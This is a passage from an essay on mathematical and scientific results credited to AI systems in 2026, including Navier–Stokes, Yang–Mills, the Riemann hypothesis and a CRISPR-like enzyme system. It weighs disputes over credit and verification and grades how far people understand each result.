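Here u is the fluid's velocity at each point, p is its pressure, ν is its viscosity (how strongly it resists flowing), and f is any outside force. A further condition makes the fluid incompressible. The question is whether a flow that starts smooth can reach infinite speed in a finite time.

With an outside force, one can easily construct a solution whose velocity becomes infinite by writing down such a velocity, putting it into the equation, and calculating the force f needed to produce it. Normally f becomes infinite too, which proves nothing of interest. The hard part is finding a flow in which the equation's other terms grow without limit but cancel so precisely that f stays smooth. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes such a flow, a vortex that spirals inwards,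 narrows and stretches as it speeds up.

The Clay Institute accepts a solution to any of four versions of the problem. Two require a proof that a fluid with no outside force always stays smooth, and the other two require a proof that a fluid with a smooth outside force can break down. OpenAI claims to have proved the second two. Its proof doesn't settle whether a fluid can break down without an outside force.

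About 10,000 agents worked on the successful attempt and found the proof 88 hours after the first agents started. People also contributed considerably. OpenAI's researchers assigned different versions of the problem to different groups of agents. When about 100 agents solved a related problem for fluids without viscosity, the researchers moved more agents to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution. The researchers also passed useful ideas between the groups.

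GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to write and check a Lean version. But a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found in October that the Lean proof does not match the written paper, as Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports. Hansen thinks the code does solve the Navier–Stokes problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. If so, the Lean check gives good reason to believe the theorem, but much less to believe the paper's explanation. The vortex is a familiar idea in the study of fluids, and readers may have to work out from the code what was new in the certified proof.

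### Whose idea was it?

It is also unclear how much of the Navier–Stokes work began with people. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had worked on related problems for almost a year. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) traces their approach to a programme begun by the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Buckmaster and Alpöge solved a version of the problem in which the fluid has no viscosity and an outside force acts on it. OpenAI started its own effort after hearing a rumour, which it later connected to Buckmaster and Alpöge.

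They had also used OpenAI's programming tool, Codex, throughout the project. In *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, Willison (2026) quotes Buckmaster as saying that they had put all their drafts into it. When Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI had trained its model on those sessions, he got no answer. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before publication, and that the proofs differ significantly. It says it cannot rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models, but thinks this unlikely.

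Even if no draft reached the model, the rumour itself was useful. Someone who hears that a famous problem has been solved learns that solving it is feasible, which is a good reason to devote a lot of computing power to it.

In November, Alpöge and Buckmaster posted a 79-page paper claiming that a fluid can reach infinite speed without any outside force. As of late that month, nobody outside the team had reported checking the proof, and the team had not yet released a numerical calculation that the proof depends on.

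### Seven hundred manuscripts

On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by one unreleased model. The Next Web, in *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026), reported that many came with Lean proofs and that OpenAI warned of possible errors in the rest. Anyone can rerun the Lean proofs, but a specialist has to read the arguments for the other results to check them.

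At a meeting of mathematicians in London in late October, several participants criticised AI companies for flooding the field with papers that people could hardly follow. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, an expert in Lean, complained that the companies were doing only part of the job.

Under the definition used so far, a published theorem remains AI-only knowledge (M−H) until a person learns it, so M−H could grow quickly just because people read slowly. Many of the 722 results may be easy for the right specialist to understand, so a large stock of unread proofs is poor evidence that AI thinks in concepts people can't follow.

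### Old techniques and new steps

Known ideas are easier to separate from new ones in two later results. In October, OpenAI announced a proof about Yang–Mills theory, the equations physicists use for three of the four fundamental forces. The theory's predictions agree extremely well with experiment, but mathematicians had never proved that it makes sense without approximations. Solving the Millennium problem requires that proof and a second one, that the theory allows no massless particles. OpenAI's model addressed only the first part.

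Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that the proof builds on techniques Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. The physicist Edward Witten, who helped to write the official statement of the problem, saw no obvious obstacle in Balaban's programme, only great complexity. He thinks ten people like Balaban would have finished it by the 1990s. If he is right, people devised the strategy and the model mainly carried it through. Witten also guesses that the second part of the problem is far from solved because there is no similar earlier work to build on. Limitation theorists would expect this pattern of models succeeding where people have already done the groundwork.

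A committee of five physicists confirmed in November that the Lean statement matches the first part of the problem. The Lean proof has about a million lines. Reading it at one line a minute, eight hours a day, would take more than 2,000 working days. There is also a 1,147-page proof in ordinary mathematical language, which OpenAI had not released by then. The committee members said they "do not claim to fully understand" it.

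The other result concerns the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. On 20 November, Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved it. A known formula estimates how many primes there are below any given number. If the hypothesis is true, the real count stays as close to that estimate as possible.

Alpöge chose the approach, which started from a simpler version of the problem that he already understood. Claude then supplied key steps, including the length of a crucial chain of transformations. Alpöge says that he is not an expert in the parts Claude worked out and that his summary of them may make no sense. This differs from the Yang–Mills case, where a human programme already existed. But someone would need to study Claude's steps to tell whether they are new ideas or standard techniques from a field Alpöge doesn't know.

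Reports differ on how far others have checked the proof. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* says that specialists have certified it, while the newspaper's other article says that nobody outside the team has reported confirming that the formal statement matches the actual problem. James Maynard, a number theorist at Oxford, said he was 98 or 99% confident.

Almost no one had doubted the hypothesis. Mathematicians mainly hoped that a proof would show why it was true and provide ideas they could use elsewhere. By late November the proof had done neither. Alpöge says the code "is full of garbage" and expects most of the argument to be unnecessary. If he is right, the proof is hard to read largely because it is untidy, and a simpler version might use quite ordinary ideas.

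### A pattern in viral DNA

Biology has no equivalent of Lean, and it can be just as hard to establish who knew something first. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (September 2026) announced the first result of a new biology laboratory. CRISPR, which biologists first noticed as an odd repeating sequence in bacterial DNA, is a bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool.

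Anthropic's scientists asked Claude to search a large DNA database for interesting examples of reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* reports that 950 agents searched for 21 hours, found more than 200,000 genes for such enzymes and selected 20 for a closer look. One agent noticed a series of short repeats in the DNA of viruses that infect bacteria. The repeats were next to the genes for one of these enzymes and an unknown protein.

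Nobody yet knows what the system does. Anthropic says early experiments suggest that it might be programmable, like CRISPR. Some outside experts quoted in Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* called the finding early and incremental. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*, Anthropic acknowledges that earlier studies had identified the enzyme. The company credits Claude with recognising the repeats and the extra protein as parts of a larger system.

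Days later, Mario Rodríguez Mestre of the University of Copenhagen said that his unpublished doctoral research described the same thing. In The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), he says that his group, which had studied the system for four years, had been sharing its research with Claude. Anthropic denies that Claude's finding came from this work.

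If Mestre's description of his research is accurate, at least one person already knew about the system, so the finding was never known only to an AI, even if Claude reached it independently. Whether Claude worked it out or learned it from Mestre's sessions is a separate question, which outsiders can't answer without access to Anthropic's training data. A useful test would be to repeat the search with a version of Claude trained before Mestre first used Claude. Success would show that a model could find the pattern without his help, though failure might only mean that the older model was weaker.

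Mestre's work was unpublished, so a search of published papers would not have settled whether the discovery was new. GPT-5's Erdős solutions, by contrast, were already in print, but Bloom didn't know about them. As more scientists discuss unfinished work with AI systems, it will become harder to rule out that a model's discovery came from one of its users.

### Which grade of knowledge?

These results can be placed among the four grades of AI-only knowledge according to what people could do with them in late November 2026.

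| Result | Position in late November 2026 | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Unit-distance disproof | Mathematicians understand it and build on it | New combination of known concepts (1), possibly with new concepts people can learn (2) |
| Solved problems from the Erdős set | Proofs checked by software, ideas mostly not yet analysed | At least 1 |
| Navier–Stokes with an outside force | Lean proof accepted, link to the written explanation uncertain | People can check it but not yet grasp it (3) |
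| Yang–Mills existence | Known techniques, but a proof that even its checkers don't fully understand | 3 for the proof, 1 for the strategy |
| Riemann hypothesis | Human approach, with key steps its co-author can't fully explain | 3 |
| Enzyme system | A familiar kind of pattern that a person may have found first | 1 at most |

The grades will probably fall as mathematicians study the proofs. The grade for Yang–Mills is likely to fall because mathematicians can start from Balaban's techniques. A result that stayed in the third grade after years of serious study would be much stronger evidence of alien concepts than a third-grade result that is a few weeks old.

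None of the results belongs to the fourth grade, knowledge that can't be put in human terms at all, but the way people choose results would almost inevitably exclude such knowledge. Mathematicians wrote the questions, and OpenAI and Anthropic announced answers whose importance they could explain. In the enzyme search, agents looking for patterns that would interest biologists narrowed more than 200,000 genes to 20. They would probably have discarded something useful that fitted no biological idea. The selection of AlphaZero concepts for the grandmasters had a similar bias.

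A new mathematical concept is more likely to appear within a proof than in the theorem itself. Lean proofs may contain thousands of intermediate definitions, and one that no textbook includes could be worth studying if much of the argument depends on it. Mathematicians would first have to separate such definitions from the leftovers that Alpöge describes, for example by shortening the proof and seeing which ones remain.
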